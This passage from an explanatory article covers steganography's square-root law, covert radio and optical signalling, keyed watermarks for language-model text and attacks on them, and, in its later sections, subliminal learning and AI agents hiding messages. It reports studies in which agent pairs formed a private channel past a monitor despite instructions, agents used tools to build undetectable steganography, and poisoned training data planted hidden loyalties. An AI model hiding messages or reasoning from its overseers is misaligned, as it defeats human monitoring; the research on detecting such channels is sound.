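Alice and Bob also need to agree on where the message is. Choosing 200 positions out of 100,000 in a particular order takes a shared secret key of about 3,300 bits, far longer than the 200-bit message. Ker found that a shorter key can be enough, but its length must still grow at least in proportion to the message. If it doesn't, a sufficiently powerful warden could compare the possible sets of positions and find the one that looks wrong. This requirement comes from a theorem about wardens with unlimited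 computing power. Against a weaker warden, Alice and Bob could use a pseudorandom generator to expand a short key into the positions.

### When the law does not apply

A sender who matches the cover perfectly leaves no evidence for a detector to accumulate, so the safe payload grows in proportion to n. The square root law can also fail for imperfect senders, depending on how they can alter the cover. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) cites a result that a sender with enough control over the cover's contents can hide a message whose length is proportional to n, even from a warden who knows the cover distribution. It also notes that if the altered object reaches the receiver without noise, changing about √n symbols can hide on the order of √n log n bits, slightly more than the simple law suggests.

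*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such laws "with a pinch of salt", because they rest on fairly restrictive assumptions. It attributes the conflicting results mainly to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.

Experiments with photographs have shown another exception to the square-root law. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, measured how the payload grew with the number of images while the warden's average error rate stayed at 20%. The senders spread a message over 16 to 4,096 images and used a detector of their own to judge how much each image could hold. The law predicts that 256 times as many images will hold 16 times as much. When the sender and the warden used the same detector, the more cautious of the two types of sender could hide 80 to 111 times as much.

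One proposed explanation is that some photographs barely affect the detector's output even when they are full of hidden data. A larger collection contains more of these images, which add very little to the total evidence. Proofs of the law assume there are no such images. The experiments used simulated detector responses and stopped at 4,096 images, so they don't show that the faster growth continues indefinitely. A warden with a 20% error rate is also still doing much better than guessing.

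### Radio signals under the noise

The same law applies to radio. In the earlier example, Willie listens to static that may include a faint signal from Alice to Bob. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved in a 2012 paper that over n uses of such a channel, Alice can reliably send on the order of √n bits, but no more, without being noticed.

To see why, let x be the power of Alice's signal at Willie's receiver as a fraction of his noise. If her signal itself resembles noise, each sample has a divergence of about x²/4, so n samples have nx²/4. Alice can keep this at 0.02, which holds Willie's error rates to a total of at least 0.9, by choosing

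x = √(0.08 / n)

For a million samples, Alice's signal must be about 3,500 times weaker than the noise. If Bob's reception is as good as Willie's, then by Shannon's formula she can send about 0.72 times the signal-to-noise ratio in bits per sample, or 204 bits in total. For 100 million samples, the signal must be ten times weaker still, so the total rises only to about 2,040 bits.

*Undetectable Radios* (Zhang, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to continuous signals. A transmitter with bandwidth W and T seconds to send can hide on the order of √(WT) bits, so 100 times as much time or bandwidth allows ten times as many bits. This square-root law breaks down if bandwidth is unlimited, because Alice can then spread her power ever more thinly, but real transmitters have to stay within a band. Zhang and colleagues also found that Alice and Bob need no shared key if Willie's reception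 is noisier than Bob's. Otherwise, they need a key whose length also grows as √(WT).

### Why hidden light needs background noise

In *Covert Optical Communication* (2014), Bash, Gheorghe and colleagues considered the strongest warden that physics allows. Willie captures every photon that doesn't reach Bob and can store and measure the light in any way quantum mechanics permits.

A pure-loss channel can lose photons but adds no stray ones, so Willie's detector clicks only when Alice transmits. A click has zero probability under the null model, in which Alice sends nothing, so a single click is enough to reject that model. She could send so little light that a click is unlikely, but then Bob could not read the message reliably, however much secret information they shared.

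With any unavoidable background light, Willie can no longer be sure that a click came from Alice. She can then send on the order of √n bits in n optical modes, which here are time slots that could each hold a pulse. Bash and colleagues proved that she cannot do better. But at telecommunications wavelengths, thermal background is extremely faint, about one photon per million modes in daytime. False clicks inside Willie's detector can also hide a signal, but a perfect detector would remove that protection.

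Researchers tested the square-root law with laser pulses and single-photon detectors, using false clicks as the background. Sessions had between 3.2 million and 32 million time slots. A "careful" sender, Alice, sent an average of about 79 pulses in the shortest sessions and 250 in the longest. The detector used by Willie, the observer, registered about 0.03 photons per pulse, so her pulses added roughly 2 clicks to 288 false ones in a short session and 8 to 2,880 in a long one. The number of false clicks varies by about 17 in a short session and 54 in a long one, so the extra clicks were equally hard to notice in both.

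A "dangerously careless" Alice used a fixed fraction of the available slots. At her higher rate, she sent about 800 pulses in a short session and 8,000 in a long one. In the long session, the extra 240 clicks were more than four times the chance variation. As sessions grew longer, Willie's error rate stayed level against the careful sender but fell against the careless ones, as the law predicts.

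### Thermal emitters that match their background

Two experiments in 2026 hid infrared signals in a different way. Everything at room temperature glows in the infrared, and ordinary transmitters can only add to that glow. In *Balancing positive and negative luminescence for thermoradiative signatureless communications*, Nielsen, Maier and colleagues (2026) used a semiconductor diode that emits more infrared than its surroundings when a voltage is applied in one direction. Reversing the voltage makes it emit less than its surroundings, an effect called negative luminescence. They used the brighter state for ones and the dimmer state for zeros, and balanced the two so that the average equals the background.

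They transmitted test data at 100,000 bits per second. A thermal camera that collected light for 3.4 milliseconds per image averaged over about 340 bits, so its pictures were almost indistinguishable from the background. But a detector fast enough to follow the individual bits could pick up the signal clearly. In one test, the receiver measured a signal 67 times as strong as the noise. The diode's signal is therefore hidden only from observers whose equipment is too slow. Unlike Alice's radio, the diode doesn't rely on noise to hide its signal, so the square-root law doesn't protect it.

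In *Multiplexing approaches to thermoradiative signatureless communications*, Radchenkov, Reece and colleagues (2026) sent 100,000 characters of text without an error at about 92,000 bits per second. They had to adjust the brightness levels because the binary codes for ordinary characters contain more zeros than ones. The average signal still differed from the background by about 2% of its peak, which they attribute mostly to incomplete correction of the detector's own offset.

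To hide the signal from fast detectors too, they paired emitters so that one brightens as the other dims, and the total stays constant at every moment. They demonstrated the cancellation with simple test signals, and it was imperfect. Each arrangement is still visible to a suitable detector:

| Arrangement | Detector that would see the signal |
|---|---|
| One emitter, balanced over time | One fast enough to follow the bits |
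| Neighbouring emitters with opposite signals | A fast one sharp enough to separate the emitters |
| Emitters at two wavelengths with opposite signals | A fast one with a filter that passes only one of the wavelengths |

The observer needs to know which measurement to make. Nielsen and colleagues point out that someone who sees a flashing light but can't read it can get better equipment, whereas someone who sees nothing has no reason to.

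### Who knows the cover better

*The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) explains that these results depend on who knows the cover distribution. Perfect hiding is possible if the sender knows it exactly. The square-root law applies if the sender's knowledge is imperfect but the warden's is perfect. In practice, the warden's knowledge is usually imperfect too.

In the example with binary digits, Alice's 2% rate lowered the share of ones from 60% to 59.8%. A warden who knows only that innocent covers contain between 59.8% and 60% ones can't use this difference as evidence, no matter how many digits he counts. To notice the radio signal in the million-sample example, Willie also has to know his normal noise level to better than 1 part in 3,500. The square-root law therefore assumes the warden has an excellent null model. If his model is worse, Alice can safely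 send more.

How much the sender can hide also depends on what the sender knows about the warden. In the experiments with photographs, the cautious sender's payload usually grew more slowly when the warden used a different detector from the sender's. In the worst case for that sender, 256 times as many images held only 16 times as much, as the square-root law predicts. A more aggressive sender with a poor detector could hide only about twice as much. Dworetzky and Fridrich found that the warden's detector could slow this growth without being better than the sender's, because the sender misjudged which images were safe whenever the two detectors differed.

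More data helps a warden whose model of innocent covers is accurate enough. If he knows that exactly 60% of their digits are ones, he needs about 650,000 digits to reach an advantage of 0.9 against Alice's 2% rate. If she cuts the rate to 0.2%, he needs about 65 million, because a change one tenth as large takes 100 times as many samples to detect. He also has to know which messages came from Alice, since mixing in other people's innocent messages would weaken the evidence.

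## Watermarks that only a key holder can detect

A watermark is structure that a developer places in generated content so that someone with the key can later identify its origin. The key helps the person who examines the text, whereas in the prisoners' problem it helped the senders against the warden. Anyone without the key, such as a student who wonders whether a chatbot's essay is traceable, is less able to detect the watermark. Researchers publish their methods, so others can measure how much structure a text contains and who can find it.

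### Replacing chance with a key

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The software around the model picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In 2022 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, proposed making this choice pseudorandom. He explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that the scheme uses a pseudorandom function, a rule that turns a secret key and any input into a number that looks random to anyone without the key.

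1. For each candidate token, the software feeds the function the last few tokens and the candidate, and gets a number r between 0 and 1.
2. If the candidates are equally probable, it picks the one with the highest r. Otherwise it picks the one with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability. This selects each candidate with exactly probability p.
3. To check a text, the key holder recalculates r for each token in it, converts each r into a score and adds up the scores. Text from the model has an unusually high total.

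The key holder needs neither the prompt nor the model to detect the watermark. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson said the function took windows of five tokens as input. Longer windows recur less often, which makes the pattern harder to notice, but a single changed word spoils more of the scores.

### Why predictable text needs more tokens

The arithmetic is easiest for a model that chooses between only two tokens, A and B. *Watermarking for Generative Models* (Mantri and Wang, 2026) gives a version where the key supplies one number u for each position. The software picks A if u is at most p, the probability of A, and otherwise picks B. The score is −ln u for an A and −ln(1 − u) for a B.

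| Probability of A | u | Token chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | A | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | B | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | A | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | A | 0.20 |

In the first two rows, u determined the choice, so the token fits u and the score is high. In the last row, the model would have produced an A for almost any u, so the score provides very little information.

Text written without the key scores 1 per token on average, with a standard deviation of 1. For watermarked text the average is

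∫₀ᵖ −ln u du + ∫ₚ¹ −ln(1 − u) du = 1 − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = 1 + H

where H is the entropy of the choice in natural units (one bit is 0.693). The four tokens in the table total 4.36, compared with an average of 4 for ordinary text and a standard deviation of 2, so they prove nothing. Over n tokens the expected excess grows as nH, while the chance variation grows only as √n. An excess of five standard deviations therefore takes 25/H² tokens:

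| Probability of the likelier token | H | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 52 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 237 |
| 99% | 0.056 | About 8,000 |

Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect a watermark grows as (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. Halving the entropy quadruples the number of tokens needed, but going from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. OpenAI's prototype needed a few hundred tokens. Some requests, such as one for a list of the first 200 prime numbers, leave almost no entropy for a watermark to use.

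### Watermarks in use

According to Aaronson (2026) in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, OpenAI's leadership decided not to release the prototype, mainly because they feared customers would leave. Google DeepMind put a similar scheme, SynthID, into its Gemini models. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID to comply with the EU's AI Act.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the watermark is weaker in short passages, factual statements and computer code, where the model has fewer free choices. If Claude only corrects someone's punctuation, it may make too few changes for the watermark to be detectable. Anthropic also warns that one older model, Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably produce the watermark if someone changes the settings that control how randomly it picks tokens.

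The developer also has to decide who gets the key. If everyone has it, anyone can check a text, but a cheat can keep editing until the detector stops flagging it. A rival could also use the key to watermark offensive text and blame the developer. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) proposes keys that work only for certain topics. A conference organiser could then check papers in one subject area, while watermarked papers in other areas would still look unmarked to that organiser.

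### Hiding the watermark from every efficient observer

An observer can detect Aaronson's watermark without the key because the same window of tokens always gives the same numbers. If someone asks a watermarked model 20 times, in identical words, to toss a coin, then without further precautions it gives the same answer every time. An ordinary model with even odds would do so in about one of every 500,000 sets of 20 tosses. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* describes tests that find two families of simpler watermark in a related way, by making the model produce text with little entropy.

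*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) closed this gap. As with pseudorandom generators, no efficient distinguisher may have more than a negligible advantage, in this case at telling the watermarked model from the original. This must hold even if the distinguisher can send the model many prompts and choose each one based on earlier answers.

The watermarking software starts each answer with truly random choices and tracks the text's empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the text so far. Once this is high enough, the model has almost certainly never produced that opening before. The software then feeds the opening into the keyed function to generate the numbers that determine all later choices, so these numbers are new in every answer. The key holder doesn't know where the opening ended and has to try each possible position.

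If an answer is too predictable to reach the threshold, the software adds no watermark. Unlike the hidden-message systems discussed earlier, this scheme doesn't have to assume an unpredictable channel, because the software has access to the model's probabilities and can wait until the answer reaches the threshold.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. If they do, a text can contain structure that a key holder finds almost with certainty and that no efficient test can find without the key. An outsider's failure to find a watermark is then no evidence that the text lacks one.

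The guarantee for the key holder requires a lot of text, however. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), a passage of ℓ symbols must contain at least

(8 / ln 2) × λ × √ℓ

bits of empirical entropy, where λ is the security parameter, which controls how small the chance of error must be. With λ = 20 and one bit of entropy per symbol, the guarantee starts at about 53,000 symbols. Detection may work on shorter passages, but the theorem doesn't promise it. As of 2024, *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reported that the scheme lacked experimental validation and would probably generate text slowly.

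### Codes that survive editing

Aaronson's watermark survives light editing because most windows stay intact. The undetectable scheme is more fragile because changing one word of the opening changes every number that follows. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) proposes a way to make undetectable watermarks resistant to edits.

A pseudorandom error-correcting code produces strings of digits, called codewords, that no efficient observer can tell from coin flips without the key. A detector that has the key recognises a codeword even after someone has changed a substantial share of its digits.

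To watermark a text, the software writes each token in binary and uses the codeword's digits to guide the choice of each bit. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances, the software copies the codeword's digit. If the model gives 1 a probability of 90%, the software writes 1 whenever the codeword has a 1, but writes 0 only 20% of the time when the codeword has a 0. This keeps the overall probability of a 1 at 90%, but the text matches the codeword only 60% of the time. At 99% the match falls to 51%, so predictable text damages the codeword even before anyone edits it.

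The codes that Christ and Gunn built contain hidden parity checks, like those in the seven-digit code described earlier. Each check is a group of t positions that would contain an even number of ones if there were no errors, ignoring a fixed mask that the key removes. The secret key lists the groups. If each digit is wrong with probability ω, a check holds with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ω)ᵗ

In noise, each check holds half the time. With groups of three and an error rate of 10%, about 76% of the checks hold. At a 20% error rate, 61% still hold, which is easy to distinguish from noise over thousands of checks. With groups of 14 and a 20% error rate, only 50.04% hold, a difference from noise too small to detect even with 130,000 checks.

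Small groups therefore survive more editing, but an outsider can find them more easily because there are fewer to search. A string of 131,072 digits has about 2⁴⁸ possible groups of three and about 2²⁰² groups of 14.

### Learning parity with noise

These codes rest on the assumption that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines it with a secret string s of m bits. Each sample consists of a random string a and one further bit,

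b = a · s ⊕ e

The term a · s is 1 if the secret s has an odd number of ones in the positions marked by a, and 0 otherwise. The error e flips this value with some probability below one half. The task is to recover s.

Without errors, school algebra solves this problem. Slightly more than m samples are usually enough, and adding equations together eliminates the unknowns one by one. Errors ruin this method because they accumulate as equations are added. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the sum of 20 answers is right only 50.6% of the time.

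*Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) relies on the usual assumption that no efficient algorithm recovers a random secret with any fixed probability of success as m grows. The closely related learning with errors problem uses arithmetic with larger numbers and is the basis for much of lattice-based encryption.

To make a codeword, the encoder picks a fresh secret and records the noisy answers to a fixed table of n questions. The hidden checks are small groups of questions whose correct answers always add up to an even number. Under the assumption, the answers look like coin flips.

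The codes need a stronger form of the assumption, called subexponential hardness, because the secret is short. For n digits, the secret has only on the order of (log n)² bits, so even an attacker whose running time is a modest power of n has a lot of time relative to the secret's length. The 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict this stronger assumption, because its algorithm is much slower than the attackers the assumption covers.

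### Attacks at practical sizes

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang et al., December 2025) presents the first attacks on these codes at the sizes that real text and images allow. The attacks target the public-key version, in which anyone can embed a watermark but only the holder of the secret key can detect one. The attacker has the public key, which contains the table of questions.

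One attack recovers part of the secret key. The attacker lists groups of t/2 questions from the top of the table, makes a second list from the bottom, and looks for entries that cancel, which avoids testing every group of t questions. Against an image watermark with 16,384 digits, this takes fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations at every setting considered, or less than a day on a computer that performs a billion operations a second. In the easiest cases, the attacks need 2²² operations, or about four million.

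Another attack exploits the way the software generates keys. The software makes a small set of random questions and builds each of the others by adding t − 1 of them together. For a text code with 131,072 digits and groups of three, it draws about 130,000 questions from roughly 860,000 possible sums, so many are identical. Identical questions have the same correct answer, so with a 10% error rate their digits agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% in noise. Wang and colleagues describe a different key generator that makes such duplicates very unlikely but requires more computation.

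The remaining attack removes the watermark. Random edits sometimes land on digits that were already wrong and correct them. An attacker who first works out where the existing errors are can avoid those digits, so every edit adds an error. For text codes of up to 131,072 digits, this takes at most about 2⁷⁵ operations. The imaginary machine that tried 10¹⁸ seeds a second would finish in about ten hours if each operation took as long as trying one seed. Raising the number of operations to 2¹²⁸ would require codes of more than 2²⁴ digits. The longest model outputs that Wang and colleagues considered, 32,768 tokens, provide about 2²⁰ digits.

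They also tried the text watermark on a small DeepSeek model, using 1,024-token answers. At the two lowest randomness settings they tested, even the key holder could not detect it. At a higher setting, the key holder detected it in 60% of answers, but the model had begun to mix languages. The attacks on text worked well only at a setting where the writing was nearly unreadable, so they matter less than the watermark's failure in readable text.

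The image results are more serious because that watermark does work. With groups of three, the two detection attacks found 93% and 96% of watermarked images with no false alarms. The removal attack erased the watermark from between 67 and 96 of 100 images, depending on how much it was allowed to change each pixel.

Keeping the table private would not fully protect the image scheme. With groups of three, an attacker can test all of the roughly 730 billion possible groups to see which are correlated in watermarked images, as Christ, Golowich and colleagues note in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025).

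The theorem covers only how an attacker's work grows as codes get longer, so none of these attacks disproves it. Chatbot answers and images are too short to benefit much from that growth, and developers choose small groups so that the watermark survives errors.

### How much editing a watermark can survive

Some limits apply however good the code is. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved that if a code's digits can take q values, no watermark built on it can reliably survive once an attacker changes more than a share

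1 − 1/q

of them. For binary codes the limit is one half. If an attacker replaces every bit with a coin flip, half of the bits change on average and nothing of the codeword is left. A detector that still flagged the result would also have to flag ordinary noise. Francati and colleagues also constructed codes that work at any rate below the limit, so the bound cannot be improved.

The limit applies to the code's digits. When Francati and colleagues cropped and resized images with the watermark described above, the pictures looked intact, but about half of the hidden digits flipped and the detector consistently failed. Removing a watermark from text without noticeably changing the text is usually harder, but Aaronson notes that paraphrasing with another model or translating can remove watermarks like his.

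### Text with little entropy

Ordinary prose leaves a model few free choices. According to Christ, Golowich and colleagues, realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) point out in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that earlier schemes with proven resistance to edits needed much more, with a fixed share of the tokens carrying entropy proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For the DeepSeek model, which has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, that logarithm is about 17 bits.

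Mazor and colleagues proved that, for any vocabulary size, it is enough for a fixed share of the tokens in a sufficiently long passage to have one bit of entropy each. Their watermark can survive random replacement of just under half the tokens, again assuming subexponential hardness of learning parity with noise. The attacker chooses in advance how to replace each word, for example with a synonym, but the replaced positions are random.

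Handling random deletions as well requires either a better code than anyone has built or an assumption that the errors are evenly spread. Mazor and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for most natural language. It fails, for example, if a user asks for an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, because the emojis, unlike the words, are fully predictable.

Christ, Golowich and colleagues replaced the small hidden checks with a well-known error-correcting code. They secretly shuffle the code's positions, secretly relabel the symbols at each position and add noise. Their watermark tolerates insertions, deletions and substitutions at positions the attacker chooses, even if the attacker has the detection key. But this is guaranteed only when a very small share of the text is edited, on the order of α⁷ for entropy α per token. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that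 is less than 1% at half a bit per token.

This watermark also depends on the permuted codes conjecture, a new assumption that the shuffled codewords look random to every efficient observer. Christ, Golowich and colleagues showed that the conjecture would be false in general if the shuffling, the relabelling or the noise were removed. They proved that it holds against a broad class of simple observers, including memory-limited ones that read an output only once. It remains unproved against observers who can save the text and work on it for longer, and cryptographers have had much less time to attack it than they have had to attack learning parity with noise.

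## What can be learned from an AI system's text alone

A developer who watermarks a model's text knows what structure to look for. Someone who oversees an AI system and reads its answers, or the reasoning it writes out before answering, usually has no key and can't be sure there is anything to find. Such text could contain hidden structure for three reasons:

- One model may write a message for another, as two agents would if they passed a secret through routine status reports.
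- A model may encode its reasoning for its own use, so that the written steps help it reach an answer but baffle or mislead a human reader.
- Prompting or training may leave a pattern in the text that nobody meant to put there.

The prisoners' problem describes messages between models fairly well. A model that encodes reasoning for itself has an easier task than the prisoners, Alice and Bob, because the writer and reader are the same model and don't need to agree on a code beforehand. An unintended pattern has no sender, but it can still change another model that is trained on the text.

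### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a striking case of an unintended pattern, which they named subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual design:

1. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue short lists of three-digit numbers.
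3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They take a fresh copy of the same model, the student, and train it further on the remaining requests and replies. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student many versions of the question "What is your favorite animal?"

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiments such students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. The format filter had removed 23–38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. Teachers trained to misbehave passed on their misbehaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

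*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a question about favourite animals can't show whether the student has acquired a liking for owls or only the concept of an owl. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested skills and habits instead. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%. In an earlier version of the experiment, a control student trained on an ordinary model's answers did not improve.

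In another experiment, a teacher model was made to cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. However, the students were also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at each step, which an observer with only the text would not have.

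### What filters and classifiers find

Gisler and colleagues tested whether one model could pass a trait to another through sentences whose meaning was fixed in advance. A teacher model told to love dolphins paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original, and a second judge rejected only about 2% of those that remained. Student models trained on the filtered paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was 18 points. The effect was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

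Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used ordinary questions and short answers. Their teachers favoured one of four subjects, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and they removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. They then tried to detect what was left:

| Detector | Affected answers flagged | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual word frequencies | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
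| Judge model that did not know the subject | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

The word test had almost no advantage, and the judge flagged clean answers more often than affected ones. A judge given the subject and the researchers' exact method for making the data flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of affected answers.

These rates understate what a judge can detect, because the researchers had already used the same judge model to clean the data. But they also showed that the visible traces did not carry the preference. After the informed judge filtered the data again, a student based on GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers, compared with 64% when they removed a random tenth of the data instead.

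Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean answers and all four kinds of affected answer. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five categories. A classifier that weak is of little use for judging a single answer, but it could help an observer decide whether a set of 52,000 answers was clean, because small differences add up across many answers.

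Judges do much better when they have the equivalent of a key. In a comparison test, a judge model given the codebook for a different, deliberate code caught all 1,035 encoded answers and flagged none of 1,035 ordinary ones.

### Using the same model as a key

For subliminal learning, the teacher's own model is the closest thing to a key. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, proved that, under mild conditions and with unlimited unfiltered data, the teacher's instruction makes the model predict the replies better than any other instruction does. An observer who has the model can therefore try different instructions and see which one best predicts the replies.

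In their number experiments, the model's average loss was 0.516 per token with its standard instruction and 0.410 with the teacher's. The difference, 0.106, estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sources. At that rate, an observer who guessed the right instruction would have odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of that guess after about 65 tokens, or a few replies.

Finding the instruction is the hard part. Hu and colleagues first put a block of numerical inputs where the instruction normally goes and adjusted it until the model predicted the replies well. They then asked the model to put this block into words and kept the sentences that lowered the loss. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

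In another test, a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, proposed instructions after seeing examples and the scores of its earlier attempts, but it never named the animal in 20 runs. The successful method needed the original model's weights, so an observer with only the text could not use it.

### How much depends on a shared base model

In the original study, the preference for owls did not pass between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the output is about.

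Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They used small models whose history they knew, and counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student:

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
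|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of the effect therefore depends on a common origin, at least with numbers. Draganov and colleagues got much stronger transfer between model families. For example, answers written by Google's Gemma-3 led a Qwen model to name Ronald Reagan as its favourite 96% of the time. But those answers were in English, and Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint traces of the preference that judge models and people could often spot. For example, the informed judge removed from the pro-British data a party checklist that included "bin liners", a term that any model that has read enough English can learn to associate with Britain.

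The outcome also depends on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained student models on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when training could change only a very small add-on to them. An observer could not have told from the numbers alone which result to expect.

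Even a test of the finished student can miss the effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student to like wolves while its standard instruction was in place. The student named wolves in 50% of answers with that instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. The researchers concluded that the whole effect was an artefact of training through small add-ons, but Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect without add-ons.

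### Why this is structure without a purpose

In the number experiments, researchers chose the teacher model's preference, but nobody decided how it would show up in the numbers. The teacher was not told to communicate anything, and its output was not aimed at a receiver. The instruction about owls changed the teacher's internal calculations, which slightly shifted the probability of every token, including digits.

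Tang and colleagues showed how simple the resulting pattern can be. They replaced each number in the training data with one drawn at random from the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers, which preserved only those frequencies. The new data still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. An observer who knew how often the model normally produces each number could find such a pattern by counting. The count would show that something had changed, but not that the change was related to owls.

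*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network that turns each preference into an arbitrary change in its output. Only a network with similar internal structure can trace that change back to the preference. On this view, a teacher that loves lions and one that loves tigers need not produce similar numbers. But the mapping from preferences to outputs is probably not completely arbitrary, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own.

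Someone could also exploit the effect deliberately. Draganov and colleagues studied it as a way to plant a secret loyalty in a model by tampering with its training data. The same data could come from a careless developer whose teacher model happened to have that preference. An investigator couldn't distinguish these cases from the text alone and would need to know who made the data and how.

### How well models hide messages when asked

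In early measurements, Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) and others scored a model by whether a receiver recovered the message it had hidden. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) points out that this score combines the writer's skill with the reader's. The researchers checked the text with a separate program and found messages in forms they had not expected. Counting these messages changed which model ranked as the best writer. A receiver's failure to recover a message is therefore weak evidence that a text hides nothing.

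Refusals also affect the scores. *StegoMemory* (2026) reports tests of 13 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. On average, the models hid the message correctly in 56% of cases, made mistakes in 24% and refused in 21%. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 79% of cases and Claude Opus 4 in 48%, but Opus 4 refused far more often, and both succeeded in about five out of six of the requests they accepted.

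Newer models can develop a hidden channel without being told to. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents worked together repeatedly on a simulated security incident. One agent knew a secret with four possible values, and the other guessed it and learned whether the guess was right. Both were explicitly told not to disclose the secret, and a monitor screened each message. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents still reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. The monitor could not see the agents' earlier exchanges, in which ordinary messages had acquired a private meaning. The result does not show how well a monitor with the full history would have done.

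An agent with tools can also build a system for hiding messages instead of relying on its own choice of words. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents running Claude Opus 4.6 could implement published steganography schemes that are provably secure.

Experiments agree with the security proofs. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that detectors trained to recognize one such scheme were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Three people who judged a mix of 250 texts with hidden messages and 250 without also did poorly.

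An observer similar to the writer may have a small advantage in reading less careful codes. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), pairs of models invented a covert language for describing images. Receivers of the same type as the sender understood more than an outside overseer, even though they had not learned the sender's language. The difference was 12 percentage points for GPT models on one set of images, but 2 for Qwen and 4 for Pixtral.

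### How accurate text-only detectors are

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *StegoGuard-LM*, tested a detector that is weaker than the writers it examines. Two models with about 7 billion parameters wrote the replies, and two with 2 to 3 billion estimated how probable each reply was. A statistical classifier combined these estimates with a few other measurements. The researchers compared 104 clean replies with versions that contained hidden messages:

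| Setting | Clean replies flagged | Long messages caught | Messages of 1–4 bits caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 1 of 104 | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| More sensitive | 35 of 104 | 104 of 104 | At least 72 of 104 |

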